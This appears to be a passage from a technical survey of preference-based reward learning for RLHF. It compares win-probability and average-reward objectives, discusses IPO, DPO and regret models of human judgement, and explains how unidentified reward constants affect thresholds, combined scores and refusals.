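Policy 1 wins most of the time against a reference with reward 0. Earning 4 instead of 1 raises the win probability by only 0.25, while earning −1 instead of 1 lowers it by 0.46. Policy 1 almost always loses against a reference with reward 4, so earning 4 instead raises the win probability by 0.45, while earning −1 lowers it by only 0.04. Ranking by win probability therefore puts reliable policies first when the reference is weak and risky ones first when it is strong. In this example, the order changes when the reference's reward is about 0.79.

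The spread of the rewards also matters. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, policy 2 would have the higher win probability even against a reference of 0 (0.537 versus 0.525). This is because the link function is almost linear over such a short range, and if it were exactly linear, reward and win probability would always rank policies the same way.

Comparing the two policies directly, without a reference, ranks them in the same order as average reward, since policy 2 beats policy 1 with probability 0.536. But direct comparison can also rank policies differently from average reward. A policy that earns 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise has an average reward of 2, yet it beats policy 1 with probability only 0.415. If only these two policies were available, the von Neumann winner would be policy 1, even though its average reward is half as large.

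The same numbers can describe two chatbots answering two equally common prompts. One chatbot scores 1 on both prompts, and the other scores 4 on the first and −1 on the second. Both measures agree that the ideal chatbot would give the better answer to each prompt, but they can rank the two actual chatbots differently, which matters for a leaderboard because it has to rank actual chatbots.

### What a small regret guarantees

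If the robot has only these two policies and the reference has reward 0, a learner that always plays policy 1 for 10,000 episodes has no regret in win probability but a regret of 5,000 in reward. A learner that always plays policy 2 for as long has no regret in reward but a regret of about 1,056 in win probability. So when outcomes are random, a bound on one kind of regret does not by itself bound the other. This applies to the theorem of Shi and colleagues, because in their setting the environment's randomness affects which trajectory a policy produces.

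If the policy can choose any answer, a guarantee on one measure gives a guarantee on the other. The same answer is then best on both measures, so the loss in reward is at most κ times the loss in win probability, where κ is the slope constant. The loss in win probability is at most a quarter of the loss in reward, because the slope of the logistic link never exceeds ¼.

A guarantee of low regret in win probability can be very weak. Against a reference of 0, an answer with reward 10 wins with probability 0.99995 and one with reward 7 wins with probability 0.9991. A learner that always chooses the second loses 3 in reward each round but less than 0.001 in win probability. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret is about 9 in win probability and 30,000 in reward.

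### Learning probabilities without maximising them

Shi and colleagues have the learner estimate comparison probabilities and also define its objective in terms of them, but a method could do either without the other.

For example, a learner could estimate the probability that each of the robot's outcomes beats a reference of 0. With enough data, it would find 0.731 for the outcome worth 1, 0.982 for the outcome worth 4 and 0.269 for the outcome worth −1. If it assumes the logistic link, it can convert these probabilities to log-odds of 1, 4 and −1 and average them. It would then choose policy 2 without ever estimating a reward directly. Another learner could fit a reward to the same comparisons, compute win probabilities from it and choose policy 1.

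To recover a policy's average advantage in reward, a developer has to convert each outcome's win probability to log-odds before averaging. Policy 2 beats the reference 62.5% of the time overall, and the log-odds of 0.625 are about 0.51. A developer who converts only this overall figure would give policy 2 a score of 0.51, compared with 1 for policy 1, although policy 2's average advantage in reward is 1.5. The overall figure doesn't show whether the wins came from a few outcomes that were far better or many that were slightly better.

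### One objective with a choice of scale

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, put both goals into one formula. The learner maximises

average of Ψ(P(y over y')) − β × (divergence from the reference policy),

where y comes from the learner's policy, y' comes from the policy that produced the answers people compared, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function chosen by the developer. If Ψ returns the probability unchanged, the first term is the win probability. If Ψ returns the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y over y')) equals R(y) − R(y'). The reward of y' does not depend on the learner's policy, so the objective is then average reward up to a constant.

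Log-odds and win probability weight improvements differently. Raising the win probability from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the log-odds by the same amount as raising it from 0.99 to about 0.993, although the first increase in win probability is 30 times as large.

As a result, maximising reward and maximising win probability under the penalty can give different policies, even for a single prompt and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards 5, 1 and 0, and both the reference policy and the comparison data use each answer equally often. The reward gap between A and B is 4 times the gap between B and C. Their average win probabilities are 0.825, 0.416 and 0.259, so the first gap is only 2.6 times the second. The best penalised policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β), where the score is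 either reward or average win probability. Changing β scales both gaps by the same factor, so it can't make the two policies equal. Both policies rank A first, B second and C third, but they assign the answers different probabilities.

The contrast is greatest when preferences are certain. If people always prefer one answer to another, the log-odds are infinite, and the best policy never gives the losing answer, however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a small sample can make a preference look certain when it isn't. For example, an answer preferred 80% of the time wins three comparisons out of three with probability 0.51. They argue that DPO is especially vulnerable to this problem, because ordinary RLHF tends to underfit the reward in such cases, which keeps the rewards finite.

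Win probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect on the best policy. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and one is always preferred, that answer has an average win probability of ¾ and the other ¼. The best policy then chooses the preferred answer with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 0.51 for β = 10, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.993 for β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues turn this objective into a training method, IPO, which fits the policy directly to labelled pairs, as DPO does. For each pair, the IPO loss is smallest when the log-ratios of the two answers differ by 1/(2β), while the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

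In an experiment with three answers, one comparison for each pair and no cycle, DPO learned to always give the answer that had won both its comparisons, at every penalty strength β tested. IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

Another of their examples is less convincing. It has four answers, and the fourth beats each of the others with probability 0.75. The first beats the second with probability 0.99 but loses to the third with probability 0.75. With β = 0.1, they report that IPO favours the fourth answer and DPO the first, and they attribute this to the lopsided 0.99. But with unlimited data and equally frequent pairs, DPO, like a Bradley–Terry fit, should favour the answer with the highest average win probability, which is the fourth (0.688, against 0.498 for the first). The fourth is ahead even on average log-odds, by 0.82 to 0.60. The reported difference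 must therefore come from the sampling, the optimisation, or a misprint in the probabilities.

Raising 0.99 to 0.999 would make the average log-odds favour the first answer, while the Bradley–Terry fit would still favour the fourth. When preferences don't come from a reward, average log-odds and a fitted reward are different objectives, and only the first lets one lopsided comparison outweigh several ordinary ones.

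### What preference data can justify

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can support. They impose two conditions on any measure of a policy:

- If the prompt, the policy's answer and the opponent's answer are all fixed, the measure must be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that people prefer the policy's answer.
- If a policy mixes two others, its measure must be the same mixture of their measures. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

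The second condition lets us split any evaluation into cases with one prompt and one pair of answers, and the first determines the value of each case. The measure must therefore be the average of h(P(y over y')), which Zhang and Ranganath call an h-win rate.

These conditions exclude some common measures. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not depend on how often the policy would give those answers. The DPO loss has the same defect, because it can fall while bad answers outside the dataset become more likely and lower the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to choose among saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss.

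But the theorem doesn't settle the choice between win probability and reward, because it allows more than one choice of h. If h returns the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the h-win rate is average reward minus a constant, as Zhang and Ranganath note. In the robot example, both rankings satisfy their conditions. They object to reward because the Bradley–Terry model is an assumption added to the data and may be false. This is a good reason for caution about reward, but it doesn't show that h should leave probabilities unchanged.

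The mixture condition is also a substantive assumption. Ni and Lai's objective is the average reward over the worst trajectories. It violates the condition because mixing two policies changes which trajectories count as the worst. A developer who cares mainly about rare failures would have reason to reject the condition.

In practice, the choice of h may matter less than how well training works. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on two datasets. A judge model supplied the labels and measured the final win rates. They tried plain probabilities, log-odds and logarithms as h, each with four penalty strengths, and no choice was consistently best. With a fitted reward and β = 0.1, log-odds and plain probabilities gave win rates of 69.4% and 69.9% on one dataset, and 66.7% and 54.3% on the other. Low training loss predicted a high win rate better than the choice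 of objective did. The experiments measured success only by win rate and used one-step answers, where we would expect the least disagreement in theory.

### Frequency and stakes

The main argument for reward is that win probability measures how often a policy does better, but not by how much. Suppose the reward for chatbot X's answers is 0.2 higher than for chatbot Y's on 99% of prompts and 30 lower on the other 1%, which concern medical emergencies. X wins 54.4% of all comparisons, although its average reward is 0.10 lower. However bad X's answer to an emergency prompt is, it counts as at most one lost comparison in the win probability, whereas there is no limit to how much it can lower the average reward.

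A reward fitted to comparisons is measured in log-odds, so the difference between two answers' rewards reflects how consistently people prefer one to the other, not necessarily how much the choice matters. A misspelt answer and an answer with a dangerous drug dose might each lose to a correct answer 99 times in 100. Both would then score 4.6 below the correct answer, though the misspelling is trivial and the dose could kill someone. Reading log-odds as strength of preference requires the further assumption that people choose less consistently when the choice matters less.

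Maximising win probability also involves assumptions about strength of preference. Against a fixed reference answer, it ranks policies as average reward would if the link were a straight line. In the robot example, the three outcomes would then have rewards of 0.231, 0.482 and −0.231 relative to the reference, and policy 1 would have the higher average. So a developer who maximises win probability accepts a particular scale for gains and losses, and that scale changes whenever the reference does.

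Average reward also depends on the differences that are hardest to measure. Policy 2 has the higher average only if its good outcome is worth more than 3, which means that outcome must beat the reference more than 95.3% of the time. The true figure is 98.2%, and the gap between these percentages equals two standard errors only after about 80 comparisons. Win probability depends only on the percentages themselves, so small errors in them have little effect.

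### When people have different rewards

So far, we have assumed that everyone has the same reward. When people's rewards differ, comparisons can fail to show which answer has the higher average reward, even if the link is known and there are only two answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* states that this problem arises for every nonlinear link.

Suppose 30% of people prefer answer F to answer G by 6 units of reward, and 70% prefer G to F by 1. On average, F is better by 1.1. But F wins only 48.8% of comparisons, because the 30% can add at most 30 percentage points to F's win rate, however strong their preference. A population in which everyone prefers G by 0.05 would produce the same win rate. With one comparison from each anonymous person, nobody can tell the two populations apart, although F has the higher average reward in the first and G has it in the second.

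Keeping the reward doesn't help here, since a Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled comparisons also puts G ahead by 0.05. As with policy 2's overall win rate, the averaging happened before the conversion to log-odds. Many developers lose even more information by replacing each pair's labels with the majority choice before fitting, which makes a 51% majority count as much as a 99% one.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average reward this can cost. Their work is the source of the worst-case guarantees for Nash learning described earlier, which limit the ratio of the highest achievable average reward to that of a method's policy. They call this worst-case ratio the method's distortion. If each person provides one comparison, and s is again the steepness of people's choices, every method has a distortion of at least

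(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

even with unlimited people. For s = 0.1 this is 1.001, because the link is then nearly straight. For s = 5 it is 2.53, so on some population even the best method reaches at most about 39% of the achievable average. If all the comparisons came from one person, enough of them would reveal that person's rewards up to a constant, and the distortion would be 1.

These ratios depend on where zero lies. Average rewards of 0.5 and 0.2 have a ratio of 2.5, but adding 0.5 to both reduces it to 1.43. Their difference stays at 0.3 whatever constant is added. Gölz and colleagues fix zero by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the percentages depend on a zero point that can't be learned from comparisons.

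Their results also show that a method based on win probability can protect average reward better than one that fits a reward. When the policy must stay within a fixed divergence of the reference policy, Nash learning still has a distortion of about s/2 for large s, measured against the best policy within the same limit. The distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with s. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, their distortion has no upper limit on some populations, even for a fixed s.

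The guarantee for Nash learning holds because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the range of possible rewards. A policy that no permitted rival beats therefore has at least a certain share of the best achievable average reward. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that RLHF does badly on typical populations. They also concern disagreement between people, with no randomness in the environment, so the conflict over the robot's gamble remains.

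## When the constant matters, and what data would reveal it

Developers don't need the missing constant to rank policies by average reward or win probability. But they also add up rewards over steps, check scores against thresholds and combine several scores into one. In some of these uses, the constant, which comparisons don't reveal, can change the decision.

### Tasks that can end early

In robotics and games, developers often fit a reward for each step and add the rewards up. Suppose a robot gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal. The direct route takes 3 steps, while wandering takes 10, the time limit, so the totals are −3 and −10 and the direct route scores higher. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the totals become 3 and 10, and wandering scores higher.

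Annotators usually compare short clips of equal length, called segments. Adding 2 to the reward at each step adds 6 to the total of every three-step segment, so the differences between totals and the choice probabilities stay the same. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind cannot determine whether the robot should reach the goal or avoid it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out this failure and report that it arose dramatically in their experiments. They suggest that the failure may partly explain why researchers commonly force all episodes to have the same length, which makes a per-step constant harmless.

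Unlike a constant per trajectory, a constant per step affects comparisons between trajectories of different lengths. If one trajectory has n steps and the other m, adding c per step changes the difference between their totals by c(n − m). An annotator comparing the two whole episodes prefers the direct route with probability σ(7) = 0.999 under the original reward and 0.001 under the shifted one.

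Segments of equal length can also reveal the constant if some of them run past the end of an episode. Suppose the robot reaches the goal on the first step of a three-step segment and earns nothing for the other two. Its total is −1, against −3 for a robot that wanders throughout, so its segment is preferred with probability 0.88. Under the shifted reward the totals are 1 and 3, and the probability falls to 0.12. The preference changes because the steps after the end have a known reward of zero, which the shift does not affect.

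### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

These calculations assume that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards, which Knox and colleagues doubt. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and one segment shows two steps towards the goal while another shows two steps away from it. Both total −2, so the standard model predicts an even split, although most people would probably prefer the first.

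They propose that people judge the decisions in a segment by how much those decisions cost compared with the best possible play. They call this cost the segment's regret:

regret(segment) = sum over its steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

Here V*(s) is the average reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is what it would collect if it first had to take action a. A step towards the goal has no regret, while a step away has a regret of 2 because the robot uses one step to move away and another to return. The second segment therefore has a regret of 4, and under the logistic link people prefer the first segment with probability σ(4) = 0.982.

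Knox and colleagues prove that preferences of this kind identify the set of optimal policies, given unlimited comparisons of all pairs of segments. The proof uses the fact that a segment's regret is never negative and is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. The segments that people rank highest therefore show which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward that reproduces all the preferences must rank the same segments highest, so it has the same optimal policies.

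"Identifiable" has a weaker meaning in the theorem than in statistics, because it requires recovering the best policies but not necessarily the reward. When every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step doesn't change any regret, so the constant stays unknown. If episodes can end early and the constant changes which actions are best, it also changes the regrets, and the comparisons reveal the difference.

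The standard model has two other weaknesses that regret avoids. One arises when annotators never make mistakes. If they judge outcomes, their choices reveal only how they rank those outcomes, which isn't enough to tell whether they would prefer a gamble to a sure thing. Choices based on the quality of decisions do provide that information. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns either 11 or −10 with equal chance, an average of 0.5. People who judge decisions would prefer the risky action, even in a segment where it lost. If the prize were 9, the average would be −0.5 and they would prefer the safe action.

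The other weakness concerns the discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. Suppose one action earns 1 immediately and another earns 2 on the next step. The second is worth 0.8 if γ = 0.4 and 1.2 if γ = 0.6, so the better action depends on γ. Under the standard model, comparisons of single steps contain no information about γ. Under the regret model, γ affects these comparisons because the regret of even a single step depends on later rewards.

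Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants steered a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid, where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. They first learned the rewards and then compared pairs of segments. After people who had misunderstood the task were removed, 1,812 preferences from 50 participants remained.

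The average log-loss on held-out preferences was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The models typically gave the recorded choice a probability of about 54% and 57% respectively, so regret predicted better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. A separate test supports the idea behind regret. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects improved more.

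The researchers also trained policies on these preferences. With 181 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With roughly 18 to 91, the regret model did so more often. The researchers collected some of the data only to help the summed-reward model, which performed worse than a random policy without it. The evidence comes from one small task whose rewards the participants had been taught, so it doesn't establish how people judge longer or less familiar behaviour.

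### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people do judge decisions, the function developers learn by fitting the standard model approximates the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), rather than a reward. The optimal advantage is the negative of a step's regret. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for all others.

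Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the discount factor. No policy can collect more than 0 in total, and a policy that chooses an action with advantage 0 at every step collects exactly 0.

But comparisons between segments of equal length determine the advantage only up to a constant. In the robot's task, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and standing still has an advantage of −1, because it wastes a step. If the fitted values are 1.5 too high, these become 1.5 and 0.5. From three steps away, the direct route to the goal earns 4.5 in total, but standing still earns 5 after ten steps and keeps earning. Without a time limit or discounting, the robot never finishes. If the fitted values are too low, a robot may end a task early when it should keep going, such as balancing a pole, because every further step lowers its total.

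Knox and colleagues express this in terms of loops, segments that start and end in the same state. If any loop has a positive total reward, the policy avoids ending the episode, and if all loops have negative totals, the policy ends it. Over 1,080 training runs in small simulated mazes, this rule was highly predictive of whether using the advantage as a reward helped or hurt.

The simpler remedy is to pick the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state, since adding a constant doesn't change which action that is. This also makes the reinforcement-learning stage unnecessary. The other remedy is to include segments that run past the end of an episode, as in the example of the robot sitting at the goal. In 30 mazes, this greatly improved the policies learned by treating the advantage as a reward. It also moved the highest fitted advantage in each state closer to zero, though not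 all the way. The preferences in these experiments were all simulated from regret, so the results show what happens if the regret model is right but don't test whether it is.

The same paper reinterprets RLHF for chatbots. Developers typically train each reply as though the conversation ended there, even though chatbots such as ChatGPT have conversations with many turns. This is hard to justify if the fitted score is a reward, since later replies should count too. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the best-scoring reply is correct. Adding the same constant to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change which reply scores best. The constant would matter if developers added up scores over a whole conversation, because a positive constant per turn would reward the chatbot for prolonging it.

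### Which ambiguities are harmless

Whether missing information matters depends on both the data and the intended use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use.

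They apply the test to tasks that continue forever with a discount factor γ below 1, where an episode that ends is followed by steps with zero reward. If people compare whole trajectories under the logistic model, the data leave two things open. One is the reward of steps that can never occur. The other is a change called potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

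to the reward of every step from s to s'. When we add up the discounted rewards of a trajectory, each Φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except the first. The total therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Comparisons can't detect the change if Φ has the same value k in every starting state, because it then subtracts k from every trajectory's total. This is the familiar constant per trajectory, and it doesn't change which policies are best.

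Adding a constant to the reward at every step is potential shaping only if episodes never end. With γ = 0.9, an extra 1 per step adds 10 to every endless trajectory but only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 to one that ends after three steps, so endless trajectories gain 7.29 more. Skalse and colleagues nevertheless find no problem with early endings, because their annotators compare whole trajectories of any effective length, and those comparisons reveal the constant. In the setting of Knox and colleagues, the comparisons don't reveal it because the segments are equally long.

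Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare all possible trajectory fragments, of any length, the data determine the reward of every possible step, including the constant. This works because the comparisons include an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero by definition. If people prefer a single step to the empty fragment 73.1% of the time, that step's reward is 1. An annotator would have to decide whether it is better for the step to happen than for nothing to happen, so the comparison is really an absolute judgement of the step.

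The test also shows that a fitted reward can be safe for one use but not another. Potential shaping preserves the best policies but subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every state s. A developer can therefore use the reward from whole-trajectory comparisons to train a robot, but not to decide whether the robot's current state is valuable enough to let it continue. If the robot moves to a building where it can take steps that were impossible in the old one, the guarantee for the best policy no longer applies, because the comparisons don't determine the rewards of those steps. All these results assume unlimited data and people who follow the assumed model exactly.

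### Thresholds, combined rewards and the option of not answering

For chatbots, the most obvious use that needs the constant is a safety threshold. Suppose a developer blocks every answer with a safety score below 1. On one prompt, comparisons show that the careful answer scores 4 more than the careless one. The scores could then be 3 and −1, or 0 and −4. The threshold lets the careful answer through in the first case but blocks both answers in the second.

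If a developer replaces the threshold with a relative rule, such as "within 1 of the best available answer", the result no longer depends on the constant. But this rule always allows the best answer, even if every available answer is dangerous. Similarly, a developer can require a policy's average safety score to be at least as high as the reference policy's. Any constant cancels in this comparison, but if the reference policy is unsafe, a policy can meet the requirement and still be unsafe.

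Developers who fit several rewards, say one for helpfulness and one for safety, have a separate unknown constant for each reward on each prompt. A weighted sum doesn't need them. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the constants are c₁(x) and c₂(x), the sum changes by w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) for every answer to prompt x, so the ranking stays the same. Taking the minimum of the two scores, which is a way to stop a high score on one from hiding a low score on the other, does need the constants. Suppose answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while answer B scores 2 for both:

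| Rule | A | B | A with 5 added to safety | B with 5 added to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Minimum of the two scores | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A's average is 0.5 higher than B's in both cases. B has the higher minimum before the shift and A has it afterwards, although no comparison within the prompt could distinguish the two sets of safety scores.

The weighted sum is essentially the only rule whose ranking doesn't depend on the missing constants. If shifting either score for all answers never changes the ranking, whether A beats B can depend only on the differences between their scores. Two changes that each improve an answer must then also improve it when made together. If the rule has no sudden jumps, the boundary between changes that improve an answer and changes that worsen it must be a straight line, or a plane if there are more scores,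 which makes the rule a weighted sum. Ranking by safety first and using helpfulness only to break exact ties is also unaffected by the constants, but that rule has sudden jumps. A weighted sum still depends on the unit of each score, which reflects how consistently annotators agree about safety and about helpfulness.

The same problem affects fairness between groups of users. A developer who wants to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group has to know which group that is, but each group's reward has its own unknown constant. The developer could instead maximise the smallest improvement over the reference policy across groups, but then a group that the reference serves very badly gets no more weight than one it serves well.

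Scores also need a common level when developers compare them across prompts. If they keep the highest-scoring tenth of all answers as training data, or send the lowest-scoring answers to human reviewers, they may be selecting prompts with high or low constants instead of good or bad answers.

Declining to answer is a simpler case, because the decision concerns only one prompt. Suppose a developer sets the reward for declining to 0 and has the chatbot answer whenever its best answer scores above 0. If that answer scores 1, subtracting 2 from every fitted score on the prompt makes the chatbot decline. Showing annotators the refusal as one of the options fixes this. If they prefer the refusal to the best answer 70% of the time, the answer's reward is 0.85 lower than the refusal's, whatever the constant is.

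### Comparing answers to different prompts

Putting answers to different prompts on a common scale requires data that connect the prompts. If answers share no features, joining 100,000 prompts into a single group takes at least 99,999 comparisons across prompts, and one noisy label per connection gives very little information. With 20 comparisons of nearly equal answers, the standard error of a reward difference is about 0.45. If prompts are connected in a chain, the standard error grows to about 4.5 over 100 connections. If annotators instead compare one answer from each prompt with the same fixed answer, any two prompts are two connections apart and the standard error is about 0.63. At 20 comparisons per prompt, this would take about 2 million comparisons. A reward model with shared features needs fewer, as long as those features describe how reward varies between prompts.

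Sun and colleagues tested comparisons across prompts with six language models (three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned versions of them). They used two datasets of about 42,000 training prompts each, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing reward models acted as annotators, labelling 40,000 pairs and making random errors more often when the two scores were close. In one condition, both answers in a pair came from the same prompt. In the other, the researchers paired answers at random across prompts. They used each fitted reward model to choose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt.

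The models trained on random pairs chose better answers. To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten answers per prompt and built two further datasets. In the first, each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked answers. Training on these pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and adding comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. In the second, each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst answers, and comparisons across prompts helped much less but did no evident harm.

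A likely explanation is that labels are more reliable when the reward gap is large. Under the simulated error model, annotators choose the worse answer 38% of the time when the gap is 0.5, but only 5% when it is 3. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often similar, whereas random pairs tend to have larger gaps.

The experiment supports using comparisons across prompts to rank answers within a prompt. It doesn't test whether those comparisons recover the constants, because choosing the best of 500 answers to one prompt gives the same result whatever the constant is. A direct test would check whether the fitted model predicts new choices between answers to different prompts. The simulated annotators had a score for every answer on a single scale. If those scores came from a model trained only on comparisons within prompts, the offset between one prompt's scores and another's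 was itself arbitrary.

Real annotators may not have such a scale in mind. If they compare a correct answer about the capital of France with a good but incomplete answer about a drug interaction, they might judge how close each comes to the best possible answer to its own prompt. This is the regret model applied to single answers. Adding c(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes the best reward and the shown answer's reward by the same amount, so the constant cancels even in comparisons across prompts. Annotators would reveal the constant if they instead judged which answer is more valuable to the user. The instructions therefore have to specify which judgement the developer wants.

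### Ratings, strength of preference and known baselines

Asking people whether an answer is good enough gives direct information about the level of its reward. Suppose they accept an answer with probability σ(R(x, y) − t), where t is their standard. If they accept answer A 88.1% of the time, A's reward is 2 above the standard. If they also prefer A to B with probability 0.731, B's reward is 1 above the standard, although nobody rated B. A few ratings per prompt can thus set the level for many compared answers. With 100 ratings of A, the standard error of its level is about 0.31.

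This requires people to rate about as consistently as they compare, and it measures only R − t. If people apply stricter standards to medical questions than to jokes, the prompt's unknown standard t(x) replaces its unknown constant c(x). This does no harm when the developer is deciding whether to show an answer, because the developer wants to know whether it meets the standard for that prompt. But the standard must be the same for both prompts if the developer wants to know which has the more valuable answer. Raters also differ in strictness, so each rater should see a mix of prompts.

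Some ways of using ratings discard the information about the constant. A developer who trains only on the gap between two ratings treats ratings of 9 and 7 exactly like ratings of 3 and 1. The gap shows how much higher one option is rated, which a single preference label doesn't, but it leaves the constant undetermined.

Adding separate ratings to DPO can improve its estimates of the gaps between answers, but the policy alone cannot represent the constant. If all answers to a prompt are equally good, each has an implied reward of zero, whether they all deserve a 9 or all deserve a 3. To keep the constant, the developer would have to learn β log Z(x), the term that cancels in DPO's derivation, from the ratings and store it as a separate number for each prompt.

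Data on the strength of preferences can't reveal the constant either. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to learn from signals of how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Such signals can show that a preference on one prompt is twice as strong as one on another, which helps to put rewards on the two prompts in the same unit. But strength depends only on the difference R(x, y) − R(x, y'), and adding c(x) to both rewards leaves that difference unchanged.

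A baseline of known value can supply the missing constant. In tasks that end, the zero reward after the end does this. For a chatbot, a developer could include a standard refusal among the options for every prompt and give it a reward of zero. Comparisons with the refusal would then show whether answering a prompt is better than refusing, but rewards would be on a common scale across prompts only if the refusal were equally good on all of them. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon may be the best possible reply, while refusing to name the capital of France is a poor one. Annotators could compare refusals across prompts to show how much their value varies, if they judge the value of each refusal and not just how close it comes to the best available reply.
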